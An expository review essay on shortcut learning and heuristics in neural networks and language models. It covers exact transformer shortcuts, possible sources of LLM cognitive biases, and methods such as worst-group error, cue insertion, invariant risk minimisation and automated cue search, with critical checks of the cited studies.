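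A light switch, for example, has two states, and each input either flips it or leaves it alone. The obvious way to find its state after 100 inputs is to update it 100 times. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes the sequence of inputs through a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of inputs.

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each input length *T*, that reproduce the automaton exactly with a depth that grows more slowly than *T*. They proved that shortcuts with a depth proportional to the logarithm of *T* always exist. The network works out the combined effect of neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 128 inputs. The light switch needs even less depth, because the network can count the flips in parallel and check whether the total is odd. These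 shortcuts are always correct and use all the relevant information, so they are neither heuristics nor faults.

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained were less reliable. On 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But on the light-switch task, accuracy fell when flips were more or less common than in training, and when the sequences were longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned which totals of flips are odd only for totals it had seen. If each input has a 50% chance of being a flip, the total lies between 35 and 65 in about 99.8% of 100-input sequences. A total of 90 would practically never occur in training, but would be typical if each input had a 90% chance of being a flip.

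An exact shortcut in the computational sense can therefore become a shortcut in the usual machine-learning sense when a network learns it incompletely. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training transformers to write out the intermediate states and give more weight to recent ones. These networks updated the state step by step and stayed accurate on the altered sequences, but they lost the speed of the parallel method.

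### What inspection leaves open

Inspecting a network can show which cues it uses. In the cow-and-camel example, a researcher could patch the internal activity that represents a camel's shape into each network as it processes a photograph of a cow. This would change the confidence of the network that weighs both cues but have no effect on the one that follows only the background. The two mechanisms therefore differ, because only the second network ignores available information, as a heuristic does.

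Researchers can also estimate how many cases a component covers, but the estimate depends on which cases they choose to test. Nikankin and colleagues looked for their circuit using only questions that the model answered correctly, with numbers small enough to be single tokens. The parity neurons in Llama cover sums of every size that Feucht and colleagues tested, but they may not work for longer numbers.

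Third, inspection can reveal how short a description of the whole computation can be. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while column addition needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. When a short description predicts a network's behaviour as well as a long list of separate rules does, it is reasonable to say that the network has an algorithm. But a compact rule isn't always a good one. The rule "grass means cow" is short but unreliable, and BERT needed more attention heads to handle the pairs on which its simple rules failed.

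None of these findings shows whether a rule's errors matter. An engineer with a complete description of the background-follower would know that it misclassifies every cow on sand, but not whether such photographs are rare, as in the meadow, or common, as in the zoo. Similarly, someone who inspected the light-switch network could list the totals it gets wrong, but would not learn how often those totals occur or how much harm a wrong answer would do.

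## Whether the cognitive biases of language models come from heuristics

Language models make some of the mistakes that psychologists often take as evidence of effort-saving heuristics in people. In an early test, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 classic problems from psychology and found several human-like errors. But a language model could make the same errors without a heuristic, because it learned from text that people wrote, because developers then adjusted its answers, or because its design makes it process text in order.

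### Four explanations

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests with suitable answers. In preference tuning, developers reward the model for giving the kinds of answers people prefer.

According to the economy explanation, the model has learned a rule of its own that saves computation, and its biases are the errors that result from using this rule. Resource rationality explains many human biases in the same way. Of the four explanations, the economy explanation is the only one in which a bias is a by-product of a heuristic in the psychological sense.

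According to the imitation explanation, the model reproduces human errors in its training text, as any model that predicted human writing perfectly would have to. If the people who labelled the photographs in the cow-and-camel example had looked only at the background, the heuristic would be theirs. A network with unlimited computation would still learn to call a cow on sand a camel, because that was the label.

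The other two explanations are that preference tuning added the bias, because people rewarded biased answers, and that the model's architecture makes the bias unavoidable. Each explanation makes different predictions.

| Explanation | Where the bias should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wherever a cheap rule fails, even if people don't err there | More capacity or computation |
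| Imitation | After pretraining, in the same direction as in people | Different text |
| Preference tuning | Only after tuning | Different rewards |
| Architecture | In every model of the same design | A different design |

The explanations can also be true together. For example, a model might learn a cheap rule because the rule reproduces common human errors.

### How often models give the biased answer

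Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey of the behaviour itself, *The Bias is in the Details*, testing 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring, framing and representativeness. Framing bias means judging the same facts differently when they are worded differently. In one of their examples, a patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The biased choice is the second surgeon, whose rate sounds better even though the first surgeon's success rate is 89%.

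Psychologists helped write 220 such scenarios. A program filled in the details of each in 25 ways, and the researchers wrote every version at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. The models gave more than 2.8 million responses in total, with some models answering at several randomness settings. The share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

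Larger models were generally less biased. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell from 57.3% with 0.5 billion weights to 38.9% with 7 billion, and was 30.6% with both 32 billion and 72 billion. More detailed prompts slightly reduced the average rate, from 39.0% to 34.5%, but the effect varied between biases. Availability bias fell from 27.8% to 12.9%, while overattribution, which means explaining behaviour by someone's character instead of their situation, rose from 33.3% to 47.7% at the third level of detail.

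The effect of size fits the economy explanation, since a larger network has more capacity and less need for rules that save it. It fits simple imitation less well, because a larger model should reproduce human errors more faithfully. But small models may also just guess more. In one scenario, people laugh as you enter a room, and you have to decide whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so random guessing would give a biased answer 67% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave biased answers 65.5% of the time on this type of bias, so if most of the scenarios had the same three options, its result would not be evidence of bias.

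Comparing each scenario with a neutral version avoids this problem, because guessing affects both versions equally. Most of the studies of how training affects bias use this method.

### Where in training the biases arise

Early comparisons of models before and after tuning gave mixed results. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) examined three biases, including belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. It found that tuned models often showed stronger biases than the pretrained models they came from. By contrast, Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) found that tuning Llama-3-8B weakened its biases on average but introduced one that the untuned model didn't have.

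Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the causes by experiment. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. They tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, which they call cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model.

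If instruction data caused the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar patterns of bias. If pretraining caused them, models from the same pretrained network should be similar. Itzhak and colleagues compared the two groupings with the silhouette score, which is

(*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*),

averaged over the models. Here *a* is a model's average distance from the others in its group and *b* is its average distance from the other group. The score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by pretrained network scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had tuned. The seeds changed the size of some biases considerably, but averaging over seeds left a recognisable pattern.

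Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data in this experiment, but a score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlapped heavily. On average, models from different pretrained networks were only about 12% further apart than models from the same one. The pretrained networks showed little bias before tuning. On a test of belief bias, for example, T5 scored −0.03 before tuning and 0.50 afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that forms in pretraining and is brought out by tuning. This is plausible, but they did not observe the latent bias directly.

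The result also doesn't establish that the models copied human errors. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so architecture could have caused some of the grouping. A rule that saves computation, if learned in pretraining, would produce the same pattern. The experiment swapped instruction data but not the rewards used in preference tuning, so it hardly tests whether those rewards cause the biases.

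### Looking for the biases inside a model

A simple rule should be visible in a model's internal activity, as those in BERT were. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for cognitive biases in this activity. They first measured the behaviour of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The order of the options strongly affected all three. On opinion questions, they chose the first option 77–79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance.

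Huang and colleagues then trained linear probes on the two models whose internal activity they could access. These simple classifiers, which draw one boundary through that activity, had to distinguish prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that discouraged it. An early version was over 99% accurate, but only because one kind of prompt began with an extra instruction. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompts so that both kinds contained an instruction with the same structure. For example, one instruction might read that earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators" of what will happen, and the other that they do not. The new probes averaged 97.8% accuracy.

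This is a better control, but the probes still distinguish two instructions with opposite meanings. Probes could be just as accurate on a model that understood both instructions and ignored them. To show that the probes had found a bias, the researchers would have to keep the instructions identical and predict from the model's activity alone which answers would be biased.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the activity affects the answers, using a method called steering. If *h* is the model's activity at some layer and *v* is the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt, they replaced *h* with

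*h*′ = *h* − α*v*,

where α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%. However, changing the activity in random directions reduced bias almost as much, with the learned directions only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. When they steered Qwen against errors of judgement such as anchoring, its scores on 25 unrelated tests fell by 19 percentage points. It is therefore likely that much of the reduction came from disturbing the model in general and not from removing a particular heuristic.

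### Whether the architecture makes bias unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that some biases follow from the way most language models process text. These models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Causal masking prevents each token from drawing on later ones, so the first token can affect the processing of all the others, while the last can affect none of them. Wu and colleagues make three assumptions:

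- attention weights, which determine how much one token draws on another, are never negative, and at least one token gives some attention to an earlier one;
- no token attends to a later one;
- the model's output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

They define the positional privilege of position *j* as the total attention it receives,

Φ(*j*) = ΣΣ E[*Aᵢⱼ*],

where *Aᵢⱼ* is the attention that token *i* gives to token *j*, and the sums run over all layers and over every token from *j* to the end. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, then in one layer with four tokens the first has a privilege of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and the last has 0.25.

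Wu and colleagues claim that privilege always declines from one position to the next. Their proof relies on later tokens attending equally to the two positions being compared, which the assumptions don't guarantee. For example, if there are three tokens, each of the first two attends almost entirely to itself, and the third attends almost entirely to the second, then the privileges are about 1, 2 and 0, so privilege rises from the first token to the second.

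Their first theorem is that for some inputs, changing the order changes the output. This hardly needs the other assumptions, because the third one already requires position to matter. Causal masking alone doesn't force the result. If the last token attends equally to all the earlier ones in a single masked layer with no positional information, the output is the same whatever order they come in. The theorem also doesn't show that early items have more influence, as the term "primacy bias" suggests. Wu and colleagues' definition counts any difference in output between an input and its reversal, so a model that favoured the last item would also satisfy it.

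In their second theorem, on anchoring, Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's estimate must carry some information about any number the model read beforehand. This doesn't show that the estimate moves towards the number, as it does in anchoring, because an estimate that moved away would also carry information about the number. Attention to a number also doesn't guarantee an effect on the answer, since later layers could cancel it. Wu and colleagues estimate a rough minimum of 3.2 nats (a unit of information) for a typical model. But their experiments used two anchors per question, and an answer can carry at most ln 2 nats, or about 0.69, of information about which of two anchors the model read.

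The third theorem concerns the computation needed to correct for order exactly. Averaging the model's results over every possible order of *n* items removes the effect of order, but it takes *n*! runs, which is 2 for two items and 40,320 for eight. Averaging over *k* random orders instead leaves an expected error of at most 0.5/√*k*, so 2,500 runs reduce it to at most 0.01. This calculation is correct for averaging but doesn't cover other methods. For example, a program could sort the items alphabetically before the model reads them. A single run would then give the same answer whatever the original order, although the model might favour items near the start of the alphabet.

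Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models, all now outdated, by placing an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences before a question. Earlier numbers had a stronger effect, and an exponential curve fitted the decline well (*R*² = 0.89). This is evidence that these models favour early information, but the exponential shape follows from an additional assumption about attention, not from the theorems.

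Wu and colleagues then applied the theory to people, treating working memory as a similar sequential process. In an experiment with 289 participants, those who saw an anchor before the background information ended up closer to it than those who saw it afterwards. They report a standardised difference of 0.52, within their predicted range of 0.35–0.55. However, their means and standard deviations imply a difference of about 0.79, and their test statistic implies about 0.76, both above that range. The prediction also depended on human data. Their formula multiplies a quantity derived from the language models, about 0.05, by a constant they calibrated on earlier anchoring experiments. The constant has to be between about 7 and 11 to give the predicted range.

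In a second experiment, with 175 people, remembering a six-digit number strengthened the effect of seeing the anchor first, and people with better working memory showed a smaller effect. This supports the idea that limited mental resources contribute to human anchoring, but it doesn't support the comparison with causal masking, because people who read the background first may have formed an estimate before the anchor appeared. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human memory differs from a transformer in capacity, in its pattern of forgetting and in how it favours early items. A better test of the architecture explanation would compare models with and without causal masking. T5, for instance, reads its whole input without a mask.

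### Whether longer reasoning reduces the biases

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can give the same model more computation. If a bias comes from a rule that saves computation, a model with more computation might replace the rule with something better. If causal masking forces the bias, it should persist, because the mask also applies to the reasoning. A reduction in bias would therefore favour the first explanation, but wouldn't prove it. People probably make fewer errors in careful written reasoning than in quick remarks, so a model could also become less biased merely by imitating careful reasoning.

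Comparisons between different models suggest that reasoning reduces bias somewhat. Knipper and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer. QwQ-32B had a lower rate for all eight biases, but Knipper and colleagues credit reasoning with an improvement only on framing, where the rate fell from 39.8% to 18.2%.

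Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found a smaller difference. For most of their questions, they first asked a model whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, was higher or lower than an anchor, and then asked for an estimate. They measured anchoring by

|median after high anchor − median after low anchor| ÷ |high anchor − low anchor|.

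If anchors of 500 and 2,500 led to median estimates of 1,000 and 2,000, the anchoring index would be 0.5. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, showed clear anchoring on 22% and 25% of all questions, compared with 27.3% for GPT-4o and 60.5% for the smallest model. The models also differ in many other ways, so the small gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is weak evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring.

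Written reasoning helps more clearly on probability puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models with and without it. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook problems and 59% on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. Reasoning improved accuracy modestly on the textbook problems and much more on the misleading ones. We would expect this if the models used quick rules that usually work and reasoning sometimes overrode them.

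The most controlled test of the six biases it covers found no such benefit. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 workplace decisions, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a bias. The bias score was

*s* = *k*(μ_T − μ_C) ÷ (*n* − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average options chosen in the triggering and neutral versions, *n* is the number of options, and *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. Kraishan requested different limits on reasoning, up to 8,192 tokens, and recorded how many tokens the models actually used over 12,350 calls.

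The absolute size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as it reasoned for longer. Reasoning models were slightly more biased than the versions without reasoning, by 0.031 on average, but this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.157). Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163. Telling the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced this score by 0.015, but this result was also uncertain because there were only five anchoring questions.

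However, the models did not always reason for as long as Kraishan allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more, but their reasoning can't be switched off, so Kraishan had to compare them with separate models. The best-controlled comparisons therefore involved little reasoning, and the results may not hold for newer models that reason for much longer.

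Extra reasoning could also fail to remove a bias because it starts from the same biased guess. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reports that a model's initial guess can affect its later checking even when the steps in between are correct. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds patterns of confirmation bias in written reasoning. A bias that persists through extra reasoning could therefore still come from a heuristic that saves computation, because a model can use the extra computation to support the answer the heuristic produced.

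Kraishan's results are harder to explain by imitation. Framing shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction to people's (−0.336). Loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but only the framing result was statistically reliable. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference tuning may have pushed the models past neutrality, but did not test them before tuning. On the loss-aversion questions, choosing the option with the highest average payoff would produce the same reversal, so whether the reversal counts as a bias depends on the norm used to judge it.

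### What a test written for people can reveal

Psychologists designed these tests to distinguish between processes in the human mind, and a model may pass or fail them for other reasons. For example, its training data may have included the test. Avena and colleagues found that models solved famous probability puzzles almost perfectly, but that performance fell by over 20% on average when the wording disguised the puzzles.

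One of their puzzles reverses the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant does better by switching to the third. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door and reveals the ordinary sheep. This was certain to happen if the contestant had picked the valuable sheep, but only 50% likely if the contestant had picked the car. The contestant therefore has the valuable sheep with probability 2/3 and should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is the correct answer to the original problem.

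This error could come from a heuristic, such as giving the known answer to whichever familiar puzzle the question resembles. That heuristic would differ from the one that misleads people on the original problem, where many see no reason to switch. A psychologist who tested these models on only the famous version would find no bias, while testing them on only the new version might lead to the wrong diagnosis.

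Defenders of the tests can reply that a systematic departure from a norm is a bias whatever process produces it. This is a good defence of calling the models biased, but it doesn't support inferring a heuristic from the bias, because that inference is about the process. *CogBias* uses "bias" in this sense and attributes the patterns to statistical correlations in training data, not to anything like human heuristics.

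To support the heuristic explanation, researchers would have to propose a specific rule and predict where else it would fail. For anchoring, the rule might be that a number mentioned in a question is probably close to the answer. This is often true in ordinary conversation, so a model that used the rule sensibly should be less affected by an obviously irrelevant number. Huang, Bie and colleagues put such numbers in some questions, for example by mentioning that a slot machine had stopped on 114 before asking how much a pelican weighs. GPT-4o's answers changed clearly on 12.8% of these questions, compared with 36.7% of those that asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. The two smallest models were affected more often by the irrelevant numbers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers used a different measure for each type of question, and the one for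 irrelevant numbers counted changes in either direction.

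## Whether the definitions identify a shortcut before it fails

Calling a rule a "shortcut" would be useful if it helped predict where the rule will fail. A zookeeper who finds that the cow-and-camel network misclassifies 90% of the zoo's photographs learns nothing more from hearing that it uses a shortcut. The label adds information only if someone can apply it earlier, when the network has been given only photographs from the meadow and classifies 95% of them correctly.

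Engineers have three main ways to try to identify a shortcut before it fails. They can compare a network's errors on different groups of cases, insert or remove a cue and see how the answers change, or train on data from several sources and keep what works in all of them. Each method requires them to know something in advance, which limits what they can predict.

### Comparing the worst group with the average

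To compare groups, an engineer needs labelled examples and a suspect cue. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) defines a group by its correct label and its value of a spurious attribute. The cow-and-camel photographs therefore form four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, measure reliance on the attribute by the gap

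Δ = *R*max − *R*avg,

where *R*max is the error in the worst group and *R*avg is the average error.

On ordinary photographs, the background rule has an average error of 5%, but its worst-group error is 100% because it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass. The gap between the two errors is 95 percentage points. The shape rule misclassifies 10% of each group, so its gap is zero. An engineer can measure these gaps using only ordinary photographs, because 50 of every 1,000 show a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

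The group errors can also be used to predict the error rate in a new setting if only the sizes of the groups change. The new rate is the average of the old group errors, weighted by the new sizes. In the zoo, 90% of the photographs belong to the two groups that the background rule gets wrong, so an engineer who knew that share could predict the 90% error rate without testing any zoo photographs. The gap alone would be misleading, since it shrinks to 10 points in the zoo, where the rule does worst.

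Gaps like this occur in real data. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identity groups, such as religions. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT to detect the toxic comments. It classified 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59.0% of those in the worst of the 16 groups.

The comparison can't be made if one group has no examples. If every cow in the training data stood on grass, nobody could use that data to measure the error on cows on sand. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly notes that Group DRO, a training method that minimises the worst group's error, can't help when the misleading cue is present in every example.

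It also fails if the engineer chooses the wrong attribute. Grouping the photographs by the animal's apparent shape, for example, would give the shape rule a worst-group error of 100%. Grouping by every possible cue isn't practical either, because two classes and ten two-valued cues already make 2,048 groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares ways to find and correct shortcuts, but it considers one cue at a time and reduces continuous properties such as object size to two values. All but one of the correction methods it compares need group labels.

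### Attaching a cue to the wrong question

An engineer who has no photographs of cows on sand can make some by editing the backgrounds. Testing the model on them checks counterfactual invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues' statistical checks don't require edited inputs, but the engineer must know the direction of causation to choose the right check.

Yang and colleagues let the language model Qwen2.5-7B search the web or run Python code, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. Searching helps with the factual questions but not with the mathematics. In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions, such as a line that looked like a label from a web index. They then gave the model new mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched.

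The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Cue | Searches without and with the cue | Accuracy without and with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 0.9% and 40.1% | 84.4% and 83.0% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.2% and 21.3% | 89.2% and 86.4% |
| Instruction on how to mark the final answer | 0.0% and 9.5% | 93.4% and 81.6% |

The test detects reliance that a check of the final answers could miss. With the web-index label, the model made many pointless searches and still got nearly as many problems right. But the amount of reliance didn't predict how much accuracy fell. The cue that caused the most extra searches lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while the one that caused the fewest lowered it by 11.8. The instruction about the final answer may have affected more than the decision to search. Yang and colleagues also trained only one model per cue, so the differences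 between cues are uncertain.

Measuring correlations in the training data would not have been enough to predict this reliance. Yang and colleagues also added cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems instead. These cues were as strongly correlated with one kind of question as the earlier cues, but they had almost no effect on how often the model ran Python on factual questions. During training, the model's accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed at 45–50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model forms a shortcut only to a tool it has learned to use well. This is plausible, but they compared only one well-learned tool with one poorly learned one, in a single small model.

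Two further experiments show that reliance would be hard to predict without testing for it. Programming cues attached to the factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning matters as well as its frequency. Yang and colleagues also varied how often the final-answer instruction appeared with factual questions. The instruction increased searches on harder mathematics problems by 11.7 points when 80% of the questions containing it were factual, but had no effect when 70% were.

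Having another language model judge each tool call, and penalising the unnecessary ones, almost eliminated the extra searches. The judge needed a standard of relevance for deciding which calls were necessary, but it didn't need to be told which cue to look for.

Testers can also insert details that no one connected with an answer during training. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, had a language model add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each of 500 mathematics problems. For example, a question about the function *f*(*x*) might also state that *a* = 7 and *b* = −5. They measured the relative drop in accuracy,

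Δ% = (accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the altered problems) ÷ accuracy on the originals.

A model that went from 60% to 45% would have a drop of 25%.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the drop shrank from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues also trained two copies of the untuned version of this model on the same problems, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. The model trained by imitation was more accurate on the original problems but less accurate on the altered ones. In this case the test adds information to the ordinary error rate, which would have ranked the model trained by imitation higher.

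Fu and colleagues interpret the shrinking drop as a sign of more genuine reasoning. They also counted the tasks on which a model's answer was determined by its written reasoning rather than by a misleading hint in the question. Changes in this count correlated with changes in the drop at −0.68 (*p* = 0.065). That *p*-value corresponds to eight data points, so the calculation seems to include the two starting models, whose changes are zero by definition. With only the six later checkpoints, the same correlation would give a *p*-value of about 0.14.

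A large drop also doesn't identify the rule that caused it. The model might be using every number it reads, which is a good heuristic for textbook problems, where almost every number matters. How much this harms a user depends on how often their questions contain irrelevant numbers.

### Training across environments

Sometimes nobody can name a suspect cue, but the data come from several hospitals, farms or websites. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats each source as an environment. It looks for a way of representing the inputs that allows one classifier to be the best possible in every environment. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, use the common practical version, which minimises

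Σ [*R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇ *R*ᵉ(*w*·Φ)‖²],

summed over the environments *e*. Φ is the network's output, *R*ᵉ is its average loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a multiplier equal to 1. The gradient ∇ measures how the loss would change if *w* moved slightly away from 1, making all the network's answers more confident or less. If such a change would help in some environment, the network pays a penalty, whose size depends on λ.

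Suppose the background is right in 95% of photographs from one meadow and 85% from another, while shape is right in 90% from both. If equal numbers of photographs from each meadow are pooled, both cues are right 90% of the time. A network that follows the background with 90% confidence then has the same average loss as one that follows shape with 90% confidence. But the first network's confidence is too low in the first meadow and too high in the second. With the usual logarithmic loss, its gradients in the two meadows are −0.11 and 0.11, so its penalty is about 0.024λ. The network that follows shape has no penalty, so it scores better under invariant risk minimisation.

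The method works without being told which cue is the shortcut, but it requires environments in which the accuracy of background varies and the accuracy of shape does not. If background were right 95% of the time in both meadows, following it would incur no penalty, and the method would choose the same rule as ordinary training. If fog made shape right 95% of the time in one meadow and 85% in the other, while background stayed at 90%, the method would favour background and cause the failure in the zoo that it was meant to prevent.

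Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether the causal origin of a shortcut matters. They inserted misleading cues into texts or selected texts in which such cues were common, so that the correlation arose in one of three ways:

- the label produced the cue;
- a hidden cause affected both the label and the cue;
- the researchers kept mostly examples in which the cue and the label agreed.

They combined each origin with three tasks: judging whether book reviews were helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. When the label produced the cue, for instance, the cue matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test.

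Invariant risk minimisation was more accurate than ordinary training on the test plots in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. At the largest gap, it classified 72.8% of the plots correctly, compared with 14.7% for ordinary training. On new examples that resembled the training data, it was less accurate than ordinary training in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The origin of the shortcut therefore seems to matter less than whether the cue's instability can be detected from the environments.

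The method also worked on a correlation that the researchers hadn't inserted. In a collection of biographies, gender helps predict profession. Grunenwald and colleagues selected biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment, 80% in the other and never in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

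These conditions are favourable because the researchers built environments in which the relevant cue varied and trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the method had limited benefits in an earlier study that used MNLI's natural genres as environments, and did better when researchers constructed environments that differed in a known bias.

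Choosing λ is also difficult. In a test with film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into favourable reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into unfavourable ones. Ordinary training gave 87.0% accuracy when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it didn't. With λ at 100, the figures were 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often names will mislead the model. An engineer who chose the training method by its accuracy on familiar cases would have chosen ordinary training in all nine of the earlier experiments.

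### Finding cues that nobody has named

An automatic search for suspect cues would remove the need to guess them. *UNMASK* is a recent attempt at such a search for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that tests whether a text has the pattern. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. To check whether the classifier uses a pattern, it has one language model edit a text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second one check the edit. It then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

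The search found ten patterns in MNLI, including lexical overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, relied on six. One pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when this pattern was present, yet neither model relied on it. This method is more useful than counting correlations because it shows which of the available cues a model uses.

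The result is weaker evidence that the search can find unknown shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these two models because earlier researchers had already established which cues each one uses. MNLI's biases are also well known, so the language model that proposed the patterns had probably been trained on text about them. On CivilComments, the search found patterns that covered six of the eight identity groups but missed "male" and "female", so an engineer who relied on its list would not have checked comments about men or women.

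In their experiment on sentiment, the program found ten words or phrases correlated with the label in each of two collections of reviews, and could test 13 of the 20. According to the test, the classifier relied on none of those 13. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since words of praise are part of what the task measures. But if an edit replaces "excellent" with "superb", a classifier that only counts words of praise will give the same answer. The test could therefore show that a model doesn't rely on any one word but miss a cruder rule that uses all of them.

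The search can only find patterns that someone could write as a true-or-false rule, so it can't find shortcuts based on topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied it to a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical checks. As they acknowledge, the search can't show whether that part has no shortcuts or only shortcuts it can't express. The estimated effect of a confirmed pattern may also be too large, because an edit often removes several patterns at once.

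Methods for images often look for groups of examples instead of rules. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes several that assume a shortcut is easier to learn than the relevant features and is absent from some examples. If a network learned shape before background, such a method could identify shape as the shortcut.

*SAGE* (2026) clusters images by similarity and reports that over 90% of the clustering matches the known spurious attribute on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of portraits. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because about 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are in front of water. A single cluster containing all of them would score about 95% on the usual measure of purity. The match was weaker on pictures of cats and dogs with four kinds of background. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also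 measures success by accuracy on groups defined in advance. These results show that a program can sometimes recover a shortcut people already know about, but they don't show how many unknown shortcuts it misses.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that a model may switch to another shortcut after engineers remove the one they found. If they edited the backgrounds so that grass and sand no longer predicted the animal, the cow-and-camel network might start to use fences or the time of day, and it would still pass every test based on the background.

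### Telling a harmless heuristic from a harmful shortcut

No test that uses only a network and the existing data can separate a harmless heuristic from a harmful shortcut. Suppose two identical networks both rely on the background of a photograph, but one is meant for use in a meadow and the other in a zoo. They would give the same results in every such test, even if an engineer repainted every background. Telling the heuristic from the shortcut therefore requires an assumption about future photographs, as does calculating the shortcut bias.

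The assumption can be modest. If engineers know that the network follows the background, they can expect its error rate to equal the share of photographs with a misleading background. If they can tolerate 10% errors, they only need to know whether that share will stay below 10%, and a zookeeper could answer this without knowing anything about neural networks. An engineer who can't estimate the share could choose a network that follows shape, but would then be assuming that shape will remain a reliable way to identify the animals.
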